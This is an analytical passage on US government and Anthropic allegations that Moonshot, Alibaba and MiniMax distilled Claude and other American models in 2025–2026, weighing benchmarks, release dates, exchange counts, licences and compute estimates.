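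| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 84.6 |
| FrontierSWE (software engineering) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 66.7 |
| SWE Marathon (long software projects) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 56.0 | 63.0 | 58.0 | 57.9 |
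| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, rating) | 1668 | 1760 | 1748 | 1600 |

K3 beat Opus 4.8 on all eight coding tests in the post and Fable 5 on three. Moonshot chose the tests, and it sometimes ran K3 in Moonshot's own coding tool and the rival models in other tools. Some of Fable 5's results include answers from Opus 4.8, which takes over when Fable's safeguards block a request.

Moonshot wrote that K3 still trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with a "noticeable gap in user experience." Gordon reported that K3 "substantially outperformed" GPT-5.6 Sol, but Moonshot made that claim only about one test, in which the models had to speed up low-level code for AI chips.

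Outside tests by the firm Artificial Analysis produced similar results. K3 scored 57 at release on the firm's index, which combines many benchmarks. That put it behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Opus 4.8. K3 was also slow, and it generated about 130 million tokens to complete the tests, roughly twice the median for other models.

Moonshot published K3's parameters on 27 July, the date it had promised. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that they take up 1.56 terabytes. Anyone can download them, but few can run the model, since Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 AI chips.

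K3's licence is less permissive than K2's. K2 used the MIT licence with one added condition, that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name. K3's licence, which is included with the download at Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, keeps that condition. It also requires a business that sells access to AI models to get a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, if its corporate group takes in more than $20 million over any 12 months.

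The licence does not ban training other models on K3's outputs. American companies already use Kimi models this way. Thinking Machines, for instance, used K2.5 to generate some early training data for its Inkling model.

### The market reaction

From the close of trading on 15 July 2026 to the close on 17 July, the S&P 500 fell 1.5 per cent and the Nasdaq 100 fell 3.1 per cent. Both indices had fallen by almost the same amounts when investors reacted to DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, but Nvidia lost 17 per cent then and only 4.6 per cent after K3. The heaviest losses after K3 were at its Chinese competitors, with Z.AI down 35.1 per cent and MiniMax down 17.1 per cent.

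Taboga argues that R1 seemed to show that good models needed fewer chips, while K3, which Moonshot priced much closer to American models, mainly showed that other Chinese labs had a stronger rival. This explanation fits the pattern, but it is hard to say how much of the fall K3 caused. Over the same three days, companies reported earnings, investors reassessed chip shares more widely and the war between the United States and Iran escalated.

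Within days Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it could not serve everyone who wanted K3.

### The White House accusation

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote on X that "we have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. In the post, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*, Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had an internal platform for distilling American models, which could switch quickly between ways of accessing them to avoid detection.

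Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot got around US export controls by using servers in Thailand containing Nvidia's GB300 chips, as Park reported in *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). American officials threatened sanctions, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the distillation charge in a statement summarised in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

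In the post, Kratsios did not say how many exchanges there were, when they took place or how the government knew about them. His description of the platform is weak evidence that the government had a source beyond Anthropic's records. Those records would show requests arriving by different routes but not the software that sent them, although an investigator could have inferred such a platform from the pattern of traffic.

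The chip charge is a separate matter from copying, and if true it shows how much training Moonshot did itself. By the rule of thumb used above for DeepSeek's V3, each trillion tokens of K3's pre-training took about

6 × 104 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 6.2 × 10²³ operations.

K3 would therefore have passed the computation used for all of V3's pre-training after about 5.3 trillion tokens. If Moonshot used as many tokens as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, K3 needed about six times as much computation as V3. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said earlier in 2026 that the company could not just add more computing power, so it had to concentrate on research and efficiency. If Moonshot used restricted GB300 servers, that would cast some doubt on her account, but a company that was merely copying a finished model would have much less need for them.

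Moonshot had not responded when Park's article appeared, a few days before the release of the parameters. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee who was not speaking for the company, wrote on X that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes AI experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and complained that the government had not justified it. As of October, Moonshot had neither confirmed nor denied training K3 on data of this kind, according to Taboga.

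### Did Fable 5 come out early enough?

Xian's dates leave out Anthropic's first release of Fable 5, on 9 June. Three days later the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone because the company could not check users' nationality quickly enough. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the full sequence.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
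| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 for all users |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases K3 as a service |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes K3's parameters |

Moonshot therefore had about three days in June and fifteen in July to use Fable 5 before K3's launch. Someone certainly used it on Moonshot's behalf in that period, because the launch post reports Fable 5's results on several tests run by Moonshot or an outside tester. As with DeepSeek's comparisons, Anthropic's records could include Fable 5 requests that were linked to Moonshot but had nothing to do with training.

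Eighteen days is too short for Fable 5 to have influenced K3's pre-training, which normally takes months for a model of this size, including data preparation. Xian is right that nobody could have built all of K3 in fifteen days. But the White House alleged only that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 "for the development of" K3, and developers can incorporate new data much faster in post-training.

Suppose Moonshot had collected a million exchanges with Fable 5, averaging 5,000 tokens each. Fine-tuning K3 on those 5 billion tokens would take about

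6 × 104 billion × 5 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations,

or a thousandth of V3's pre-training. At the speed DeepSeek reached when training V3, its cluster of 2,048 chips could do this in an hour and a quarter. K3 is a larger model and would probably run less efficiently, but even ten times as long is less than a day. Collecting the exchanges need not have taken long either. Anthropic counted 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days that same summer.

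The order of the stages is a bigger obstacle. Moonshot did its supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning, and it trained a set of specialist models before combining them. By 1 July most of that work must have been finished or well under way. Moonshot also needed a nearly final model some days before the launch to run its tests, one of which allowed each model up to 24 hours.

Moonshot could still have used answers collected in July for a late round of fine-tuning, though this might have disrupted what K3 had already learned. It could also have used Fable 5 to grade K3's answers during the last rounds of reinforcement learning. Answers from the three days in June fit the normal order of training better because they would have arrived five weeks before K3's launch, but Moonshot would have had to start collecting them almost as soon as Fable 5 was released.

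The later publication of the parameters probably doesn't extend the period. The technical report of 27 July gives the same scores on the main tests as the launch post, which suggests that Moonshot published the same model it had launched. Fable 5 outputs from late July would more likely have been used to train a successor.

Given these dates, Fable 5 could have made a small contribution to K3, but it is unlikely to account for most of K3's ability.

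### The agencies' version and its list of teachers

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the White House's charge in slightly stronger terms. They wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3 and had used data from GPT-4o to train K2. They gave no number of exchanges for either model, so "significant" could refer to the amount of data, which is easier to reconcile with the dates, or to its effect on K3.

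The claim about GPT-4o doesn't have this timing problem, because OpenAI released that model in May 2024, fourteen months before K2. The agencies date Moonshot's campaign to "at least mid-2025", when K2 was almost finished, but "at least" allows for an earlier start. GPT-4o could have supplied examples of ordinary conversation or writing. It is a less likely source of K2's strength in science, where K2 was well ahead of even GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model.

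The agencies also list 18 models that Moonshot allegedly used to obtain software engineering and mathematics skills, as well as material for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The list is careless in places. It names one model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and by its popular name, "Nano Banana". It also includes GPT-3, a 2020 model whose original versions OpenAI withdrew in January 2024, more than a year before the campaign supposedly began. The agencies may have meant GPT-3.5.

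The inclusion of GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model, is a more serious problem. OpenAI released the model in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone run, modify and redistribute it, including commercially, and does not restrict training other models on its outputs. Moonshot could have run it on its own computers without an OpenAI account or a reseller, since a model of that size needs only one good graphics card. If it did, the agencies' list of malicious distillation includes a use that OpenAI expressly allowed.

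Apart from Fable 5, every model on the list was available by October 2025. The agencies name no Claude, GPT or Gemini model from the eight months before Fable 5's release, when Moonshot released K2.5 and K2.6. The agencies seem to have taken most of the list from an investigation of Moonshot's activity in 2025 and added Fable 5 from another source. Most of the listed models came out too late to have helped train the original K2, but they could have contributed to K2 Thinking or K2.5.

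### Anthropic's evidence points to Opus

Anthropic's case against Moonshot is more detailed than the government's but mostly about other models. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Moonshot had used hundreds of fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. The requests focused on coding, data analysis, software tool use, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. Later in the campaign, Moonshot allegedly tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning.

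Anthropic said it identified Moonshot by matching data attached to the requests with the public profiles of senior staff. That would be strong evidence if nobody was impersonating those people. Anthropic did not say which Kimi model the exchanges helped to train. The interest in vision would fit K2.5, the first K2 model to accept images, which came out four weeks before the disclosure.

In its September report, Anthropic counted over 23 million more exchanges between May and July 2026, nearly seven times the earlier total. If Moonshot had taken large amounts of data from Fable 5, one would expect Anthropic to have reported it there. But Anthropic writes that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable, and it names the model only in its account of Z.AI, which allegedly tried to use Fable and gave up. Anthropic says the distillation campaigns it found after February targeted its Opus-class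 models.

Anthropic's silence on whether Moonshot copied Fable 5 makes the White House's claim noticeably weaker. Anthropic had good reason to publicise the copying of its best generally available model, and it published its report well after Kratsios made the charge. The claim could still be true, since the government may have information that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish, and Moonshot could have bought Fable 5 conversations from a reseller without Anthropic connecting them to Moonshot.

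Opus is the more plausible teacher for K3, if K3 had an American teacher at all. Moonshot could have used exchanges from May and early June in supervised fine-tuning and still had time for the later stages of training. It would not be surprising if K3 then beat Opus 4.8 on coding tests, because reinforcement learning can make a student model better than its teacher. Anthropic does not make this claim about K3, and says only that Moonshot used the reasoning it recovered to train "its models".

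### Kimi customers who received Claude's answers

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period, the vast majority sent to Opus. They came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, about what an ordinary user might send. Watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, as the agencies advise, would not have caught many of them.

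Some requests contained material that the customers are unlikely to have knowingly sent to an American company. One user, who Anthropic thinks is probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. An engineer building a system for a large state-owned company exposed internal code and working login details from several Chinese firms. Anthropic says it does not know whether Moonshot had told its customers that their requests were going to an American company.

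As in DeepSeek's case, passing requests to Claude is not in itself distillation. Moonshot might have done so because it was short of computing power, a problem that became public when it paused subscriptions in July, or because it wanted to give some customers better answers than Kimi could. Opus 4.8 costs more than even K3, so this would have been a poor business at official prices, but the resellers' discounts could have made it profitable.

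The charge of distillation depends on what Moonshot did with Claude's answers. Anthropic says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges and built a system to recover the hidden reasoning behind them. A company that only wanted to answer its customers would not need that reasoning, so this is the best evidence that Moonshot was collecting training data. Anthropic could have seen the recovery in its own records, because it involved further requests to Claude, but it could not so easily see whether Moonshot used the results to train a model.

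The 300,000 requests also make up little more than 1 per cent of the 23 million exchanges Anthropic counted, even if all of them fell between May and July. Anthropic does not say how many of the rest came from Kimi customers, how many Moonshot generated purely to collect training data, or how many it eventually used.

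## Alibaba: the Qwen models and the largest alleged campaign

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic counted roughly 190 million exchanges and attributed over 151 million of them to Alibaba. The Hangzhou-based e-commerce and cloud group is also by far the largest business on the agencies' list, and its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong.

Alibaba designs its own AI chips through a subsidiary called T-Head and has its own data centres to run them in. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual conference in September that AI would depend on models, chips and cloud computing, according to *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site DoNews. The US government has cleared about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, but the Chinese government has discouraged them from buying the chips, according to Tom's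 Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code*. Alibaba also owns a stake in Moonshot, so it stands to profit from Kimi as well as from its own models.

### A team without a settled leader

Alibaba introduced its Qwen models in August 2023. In November 2025 it launched a consumer app of the same name, which passed 100 million monthly users within two months, according to Caixin (2026).

The team then lost three senior people in early 2026. Hui Binyuan, who led its work on coding, left in January and joined Meta. Lin Junyang, who led the whole project, resigned on 4 March, and Yu Bowen, the head of post-training, left the same week. Willison (2026), in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, pointed to a reorganisation that had reportedly put a researcher from Google's Gemini team in charge, but could not confirm it. Zhou Hao, formerly of Google DeepMind, took over Yu's duties, according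 to Yicai Global's *Qwen AI Head Quits*.

Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business, stepped in to run Qwen. DoNews' *周靖人走下主舞台* (2026) recounts how Alibaba reorganised its AI work in March, April and June. After the last reorganisation, the model builders belonged to a division called Token Foundry, which reported directly to Wu, and Zhou Jingren had become chief scientist, with a new research institute to set up. Alibaba did not appoint a new head of Qwen, Dayiheng Liu, until late September, about two weeks after the advisory, according to The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*.

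The agencies describe activity in late 2025, when Lin and Yu were still in their posts, while Anthropic's counts begin seven weeks after they left. If both accusations are true, the practice continued after the leadership changed. Neither the agencies nor Anthropic's September report named any of these people.

### Which Qwen models anyone can download

Alibaba built Qwen's reputation on open-weight models, but for a long time it kept the largest ones to itself.

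| Line | When it came out | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | from April 2025 | mostly open, including the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder; Qwen3-Max closed |
| Qwen 3.5 | February and March 2026 | released as an open-weight family |
| Qwen 3.6 | between Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.7 | 27B and 35B-A3B open; Plus and Max-Preview closed |
| Qwen 3.7 | from 20 May 2026 | Max and Plus closed |
| Qwen 3.8 | from 2 August 2026 | Max and 27B open |

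In the names, 27B means 27 billion parameters, and 35B-A3B means 35 billion with 3 billion active.

Alibaba had a commercial reason to close its best models. Analysts told Yicai Global that giving models away limited what the company could earn by selling access to them. Alibaba had already kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025, when Lin was still in charge. That model had a trillion parameters and was pre-trained on 36 trillion tokens. Both 3.7 models were closed too, so VentureBeat was partly right to present Qwen3.7-Max as the turn that many observers had feared after the departures in March, but Alibaba had begun closing models before those departures.

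In August 2026, within a week of unveiling Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba let anyone download the model's 2.4 trillion parameters. It had not done this for any earlier Max model. The newsletter article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* presents the release as a response to Kimi K3, whose parameters Moonshot had published days earlier. The downloadable version handles only text, while the version Alibaba runs for customers also accepts images.

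Qwen3.8-Max was Alibaba's leading model at the time of the advisory. In late September it ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index of agentic tasks and seventh on the firm's general index, according to DoNews. By then Alibaba was training Qwen 4 and planned to release a 27-billion-parameter open-weight version first.

### One sentence from the agencies

The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Alibaba of distilling GPT-5 in late 2025, along with Claude models that they list as "Claude-4", "Claude Opus" and "Claude Sonnet". They say the aim was to make Alibaba's own models better at software engineering, customer-service dialogue and "image/character creation". They also say that Alibaba wanted help combining reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning and distillation. They don't give the number of exchanges or name a version of Qwen.

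The charge fits the release dates, since Claude 4 and GPT-5 were both out by August 2025. But it fits mainly because it is so vague. Claude 4 was a family of two models, Opus and Sonnet, so the agencies' four names might refer to only three models. If the exchanges did help to train a Qwen model, it was most likely Qwen 3.5, which came out in early 2026.

Customer-service dialogue is a plausible target for Alibaba, whose marketplaces serve huge numbers of merchants and shoppers. Image creation is harder to understand, because Claude does not generate pictures the way an image model does. The agencies may mean written descriptions for an image model, or characters for role-play.

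The agencies do not mention the 2026 campaign, although Anthropic had described it to senators three months earlier. Their totals for all six companies combined, "billions of tokens" and "millions" of exchanges, also look too small to include it. If Anthropic's 151 million exchanges averaged just 1,000 tokens, they would come to 151 billion tokens for Alibaba alone. The agencies seem to have used older material, including some about GPT-5 that could not have come from Anthropic's logs. Their charge therefore adds some separate support for the claim that Alibaba distilled American models, but does not support Anthropic's figures for 2026.

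### Anthropic's two counts overlap

Anthropic first accused Alibaba in its 10 June letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had mainly sought Claude's skills in software engineering and agentic reasoning, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Anthropic's September report, published two days after the advisory, covers a longer period and gives a much larger number.

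| | June letter | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 22 April to 5 June (45 days) | May to July (92 days) |
| Exchanges | over 28.8 million | over 151 million |
| Average per day | about 640,000 | about 1.6 million |
| Fraudulent accounts | almost 25,000 | nearly 5,000 in one pool; no figure for a second |

The two totals add up to about 180 million, but that sum counts some exchanges twice because both periods include the 36 days from 1 May to 5 June. If Alibaba's activity was spread evenly over the period in the letter, about 23 million of the letter's 28.8 million exchanges fell in those 36 days, and the total from 22 April to the end of July is closer to 157 million. If Anthropic's September count is right, the total is at least 151 million.

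At least 122 million of the exchanges in the September count were not in the letter. Some of them are probably exchanges from May that Anthropic missed in June and later linked to Alibaba. If they all took place after 5 June, Alibaba was sending about 2.2 million requests a day in the weeks after Anthropic had accused it, more than three times the earlier rate. That is possible, since Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day, but Alibaba would have had to sustain almost three quarters of that peak for eight weeks.

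The account figures are harder to reconcile. Anthropic says that Alibaba used two main pools of accounts and moved to the second when Anthropic banned the first. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, and at the peak the requests came from just over 3,500. Both numbers are far below the 25,000 in the letter, and Anthropic does not explain the difference. Most of the 25,000 may have been short-lived accounts that Alibaba replaced as Anthropic closed them, or they may have belonged to the second pool.

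### What the exchanges were for

Anthropic's best evidence of distillation is the form of the requests. It says that Alibaba's system added the same instruction to each one, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and that Alibaba then turned the results into examples for supervised fine-tuning. An ordinary programmer using a cheap reseller has no reason to do this. The instruction would also help Anthropic distinguish these requests from those of other customers using the same accounts.

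Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude as an assistant in its own AI research as well as for distillation. Alibaba's engineers allegedly had Claude help with research on model design and with building model-development software and practice tasks for reinforcement learning. That would break Anthropic's rules for Chinese companies, but it isn't in itself distillation. Anthropic does not say whether its count of 151 million exchanges includes the research requests or, if so, how many there were. It accuses DeepSeek and Moonshot of serving Claude's answers to their own customers, but does not accuse Alibaba of this.

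An exchange can also be one small step in a long task, because a model usually needs a new request each time it uses a tool and reads the result. In Alibaba's own demonstration of Qwen3.7-Max, the model used tools 1,158 times in 35 hours on a single programming problem. At one exchange per use, 151 million exchanges would cover only about 130,000 tasks of that length, or more if the tasks were shorter. That would still be a very large collection of training material, since long worked examples of this kind are scarce, but it would contain far fewer than 151 million separate problems.

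### Could the exchanges have trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7?

Anthropic says that Alibaba used the exchanges to distil Claude into three generations of models, Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The dates fit Qwen 3.7 much better than Qwen 3.5.

Alibaba released the small Qwen 3.5 models on 2 March 2026, according to Caixin (2026), and Willison was writing about the family by 4 March. Anthropic's earliest count of exchanges begins on 22 April, so none of those it has counted could have helped to train the Qwen 3.5 models that people were downloading in March.

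For the claim to be true of those models, Alibaba must have been collecting Claude's outputs by February at the latest. The activity that the agencies allege in late 2025 would be early enough, but it would predate the models that Anthropic says the campaign targeted, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, less than four weeks before the small Qwen 3.5 models came out and even closer to the release of the earlier ones. Opus 4.7 came later. Anthropic also did not mention Alibaba in its disclosure of 23 February. If Alibaba was already running a large campaign, Anthropic had either not noticed it or not yet worked out who was responsible.

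Anthropic could also mean that Alibaba kept training versions of Qwen 3.5 after their release, for its own use or as a base for later models. It may have good evidence for this, such as requests in which Alibaba's engineers asked Claude for help with their training software and named the model they were working on. Anthropic has published no such evidence, so outsiders can judge only from the dates.

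The Qwen 3.6 models fall in between. Alibaba released them before 20 May, when it unveiled Qwen3.7-Max (TechNode, 2026). At most, the first 19 of the 92 days in Anthropic's September count and the first four weeks of the period in the June letter came early enough to help with any Qwen 3.6 model.

The claim about Qwen3.7-Max is the easiest of the three to accept. At the average rate in the June letter, Alibaba would have collected about 18 million exchanges between 22 April and the model's unveiling. These would have come too late to affect pre-training but in time for some post-training, as with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5.

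The skills match too. Anthropic says that Alibaba targeted software engineering, tasks that take many steps, and "kernel development", meaning the low-level code that runs calculations on AI chips. In Alibaba's 35-hour demonstration, Qwen3.7-Max had to speed up a kernel on a chip it had not encountered in training. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that the new code ran about ten times as fast as a standard version, but notes that nobody outside Alibaba had confirmed the result. The match is suggestive, but Moonshot also tested K3 on kernels, and every leading lab wants a model that can work for hours unaided. Alibaba also wants one because it has to adapt its software to T-Head's chips.

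The obvious candidate is Qwen3.8-Max, which Anthropic leaves out. Alibaba unveiled it on 2 August, after all 151 million exchanges had taken place. Most of the exchanges probably date from June and July, too late to contribute to Qwen3.7-Max but in time for at least the last stages of Qwen3.8-Max's development. Qwen3.8-Max had been available for more than five weeks when Anthropic published its September report, though Anthropic may have had no evidence about how Alibaba trained it. Still, the published accusation combines a count of exchanges from one period with a list of models that Alibaba mostly finished in another.

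### Alibaba's silence and its dispute with the Pentagon

Alibaba has not publicly answered the distillation charge in any detail. It did not immediately respond to Freifeld in June, and it had no comment for The Next Web. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) includes no reply from Alibaba to the September report. Tom's Hardware wrote in July that Alibaba had "denied wrongdoing", but it quoted no statement, and the other coverage does not mention one. The phrase may refer to Alibaba's denial of ties to the Chinese military.

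That denial belongs to a separate dispute. On 8 June, two days before Anthropic's letter, the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies, called the Section 1260H list after the law that created it. Slaughter and Smith (2026) count 65 additions that day, including subsidiaries. Alibaba sued two weeks later, saying the decision had "no basis in fact or law", according to The Next Web's *Alibaba sues the Pentagon to get off its Chinese military companies list* (2026).

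Alibaba was still on the list in September 2026. *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that in October a federal judge blocked a related rule that had made it hard for the company to hire lobbyists, but left the listing in place. The listing restricts Pentagon contracts with the company and, from 2027, the Pentagon's purchases of its products through third parties, but it is not a formal sanction. Anthropic cited the listing in the June letter, although it is based on alleged help to China's military and has no bearing on whether Alibaba copied Claude.

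Alibaba's only visible response to Anthropic was to ban its products. Citing security, Alibaba ordered employees to stop using Claude Code from 10 July and switch to its own assistant, Qoder, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026). On 30 June, a Reddit user had reported finding undisclosed code in Claude Code that checked whether a user was connecting through a proxy, whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone, and whether the proxy's address matched a list of Chinese companies that reportedly included Alibaba. Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar confirmed that the company had been running such an experiment to counter resellers and distillation, and said it had removed the code.

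This episode affects how to read Anthropic's figures. The hidden check reached users on 2 April, and the period in the June letter begins on 22 April. Anthropic has not said whether it used the check to identify Alibaba. If it did, 22 April might be roughly when Anthropic became able to see the activity, which could have started much earlier. And if Alibaba had to tell its staff to stop using Claude Code, some of them were presumably using it for ordinary programming. The check would have flagged them too, so Anthropic would have needed other evidence, such as the repeated instruction, to distinguish them from anyone copying its models.

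### Objections from China and elsewhere

The fullest Chinese response came in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute. Tian said that distillation was common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder" behind it. He also said that Chinese companies had progressed by using lawful data, but offered no evidence about Alibaba. Anthropic later also accused SenseTime.

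Chen and Zhang also point out that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had accused it of training Claude on their books without permission. This is embarrassing for a company that complains of others taking its work, and it helps explain why some people have little sympathy for its complaint, but it doesn't show whether Alibaba sent the requests.

Anthropic's financial interest is a better reason for caution. It filed confidentially to go public in the same month as the letter, when investors valued it at $965 billion, and cheap imitations of Claude threatened that value. In the letter, it asked for penalties on companies that distil American models, continued limits on chip exports, and clearer antitrust rules so that American labs could share information. But a company about to sell shares also has something to lose by announcing that a competitor can copy its main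 product through fake accounts. Osmonbekov (2026) raised that problem in a Fortune article on whether the leading labs can defend their advantage at all. Investors took the accusation seriously enough that Alibaba's New York shares fell more than 3 per cent.

Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, does not dispute that Alibaba ran the campaign, but doubts that Washington can stop the copying. Uren thinks the resellers have enough paying customers to survive most restrictions, so labs could keep buying the conversations that pass through them. Anthropic had suggested pressuring Alibaba directly, since Alibaba does business in the United States and answers to American investors and regulators. Uren thinks this is more promising than going after resellers, but expects the Trump administration to put its trade relationship with China first.

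## MiniMax: the M-series models and the use of Claude Code

In February 2026, when Anthropic first accused Chinese companies of distilling Claude, it attributed over 13 million of the roughly 16 million exchanges to MiniMax. MiniMax had listed its shares in Hong Kong six weeks earlier. Because it must publish accounts, outsiders know much more about its finances than about DeepSeek's or Moonshot's.

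### From companion apps to business customers

MiniMax is based in Shanghai and had 568 full-time employees in June 2026. Its founder, Yan Junjie, is chairman and chief executive. The company used to earn most of its money from consumer apps such as Talkie, where people chat with AI characters, and Hailuo AI, which generates video. It raised about HK$4.8 billion ($615 million) in its listing on 9 January 2026, according to *迈普思集团助力MiniMax成功完成香港首次公开募股* (2026), an announcement by Maples Group, a law firm that worked on the deal. Its backers include Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund and Alibaba, which also owns part of Moonshot.

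The figures below come from MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $30.4 million | $116.6 million |
| Part of revenue from businesses and developers | $9.2 million | $73.9 million |
| Research and development | $124.3 million | $296.9 million |
| Loss | $402.2 million | $358.0 million |
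| Adjusted loss | $138.7 million | $293.0 million |

MiniMax's adjusted loss more than doubled. The unadjusted loss shrank, but only because of an accounting item that the adjusted figure leaves out. Before the listing, MiniMax had to treat its early investors' preferred shares as a debt, which grew as the company became more valuable. MiniMax attributes the rise in research spending mainly to the cloud services it rents for training.

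Growth then sped up. In August, Yan put annual recurring revenue at more than $800 million, according to Yicai's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026). That is about $67 million a month, compared with an average of $19 million in the first half of the year. Yan said business customers accounted for about 80 per cent of this revenue, up from about 30 per cent a year earlier. MiniMax links the growth to demand for its models among developers and for agentic work. The accusations concern the same skills, which are behind what is now the most important part of its business.

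### M2, M3 and their licences

MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use it commercially. The model has 230 billion parameters, less than a quarter of Kimi K2's total, and only 10 billion are active. It still ranked first among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's general index, according to *Open-Weights Coding Leader*, a newsletter article about the release.

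M2.1 followed in December and M2.5 in February 2026. By M2.7, MiniMax had tightened its licence terms. DataNorth's *MiniMax launches M3* reports that the M2.7 licence restricted commercial use without prior written authorisation.

M3 went on sale on 1 June 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3*, and MiniMax published its parameters within days. It was still the company's leading model when the agencies issued their advisory. M3 has 428 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active, and accepts images and video as well as text. It can process a million tokens at once. To reduce the computation this requires, M3 uses sparse attention, processing each new token with only selected parts of the earlier text. MiniMax says that at a million tokens, M3 needs a twentieth of the computation per token that M2 would need, though M2 accepted only about 204,000 tokens.

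VentureBeat's *MiniMax M3 debuts, eclipsing GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro* reported that M3 beat those two models on key benchmarks at 5 to 10 per cent of the cost. Anthropic released the more capable Claude Fable 5 eight days after M3 launched.

MiniMax promised an open-source licence before it published M3's parameters. But NVIDIA's page for the model, *minimaxai / minimax-m3* (2026), lists the licence as the "Non-Commercial MiniMax License". Open-source licences normally allow commercial use. Anyone can download M3, but a business can't assume that it may sell a product built on it. MiniMax now earns most of its revenue by selling access to its models, so it has a reason to stop other companies from selling access to M3.

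MiniMax put a preview of M3.1 Flash online on 28 September (刘晓洁, *MiniMax新模型M3.1-Flash-Preview上线*, 2026) and released the model's parameters on 23 October (TechNode, *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model*, 2026). The much larger M4, with about 2.7 trillion parameters, came out on 3 December. MiniMax designed it to run efficiently on Huawei's chips, according to cnyes' *#MiniMax 新聞*.

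### Copying Claude, using Claude and renaming Claude

The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that in late 2025 MiniMax distilled chain-of-thought reasoning, software engineering skills and material for both kinds of post-training to improve M2. They list the sources as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a model they call "Gemini 1", as well as Claude Sonnet 4, an unspecified "Claude Opus" and Claude Code. The agencies do not say how many exchanges were involved.

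Claude Code stands out on the list because it is a tool rather than a model. Programmers use it to give work to a Claude model, which then reads files, edits code and runs tests. Records of that work are good training material, which may be why the agencies included it.

The agencies also say that MiniMax used Claude Code to write, analyse and refine code for its own software, which is what Anthropic sells the tool for. This would have been unauthorised, because Anthropic bars Chinese companies from using it, but it is not distillation unless MiniMax kept the sessions and trained on them. The agencies do not say that it did. Claude could have sped up MiniMax's work considerably, for example by helping to write its training software, without MiniMax training M2 on Claude's answers.

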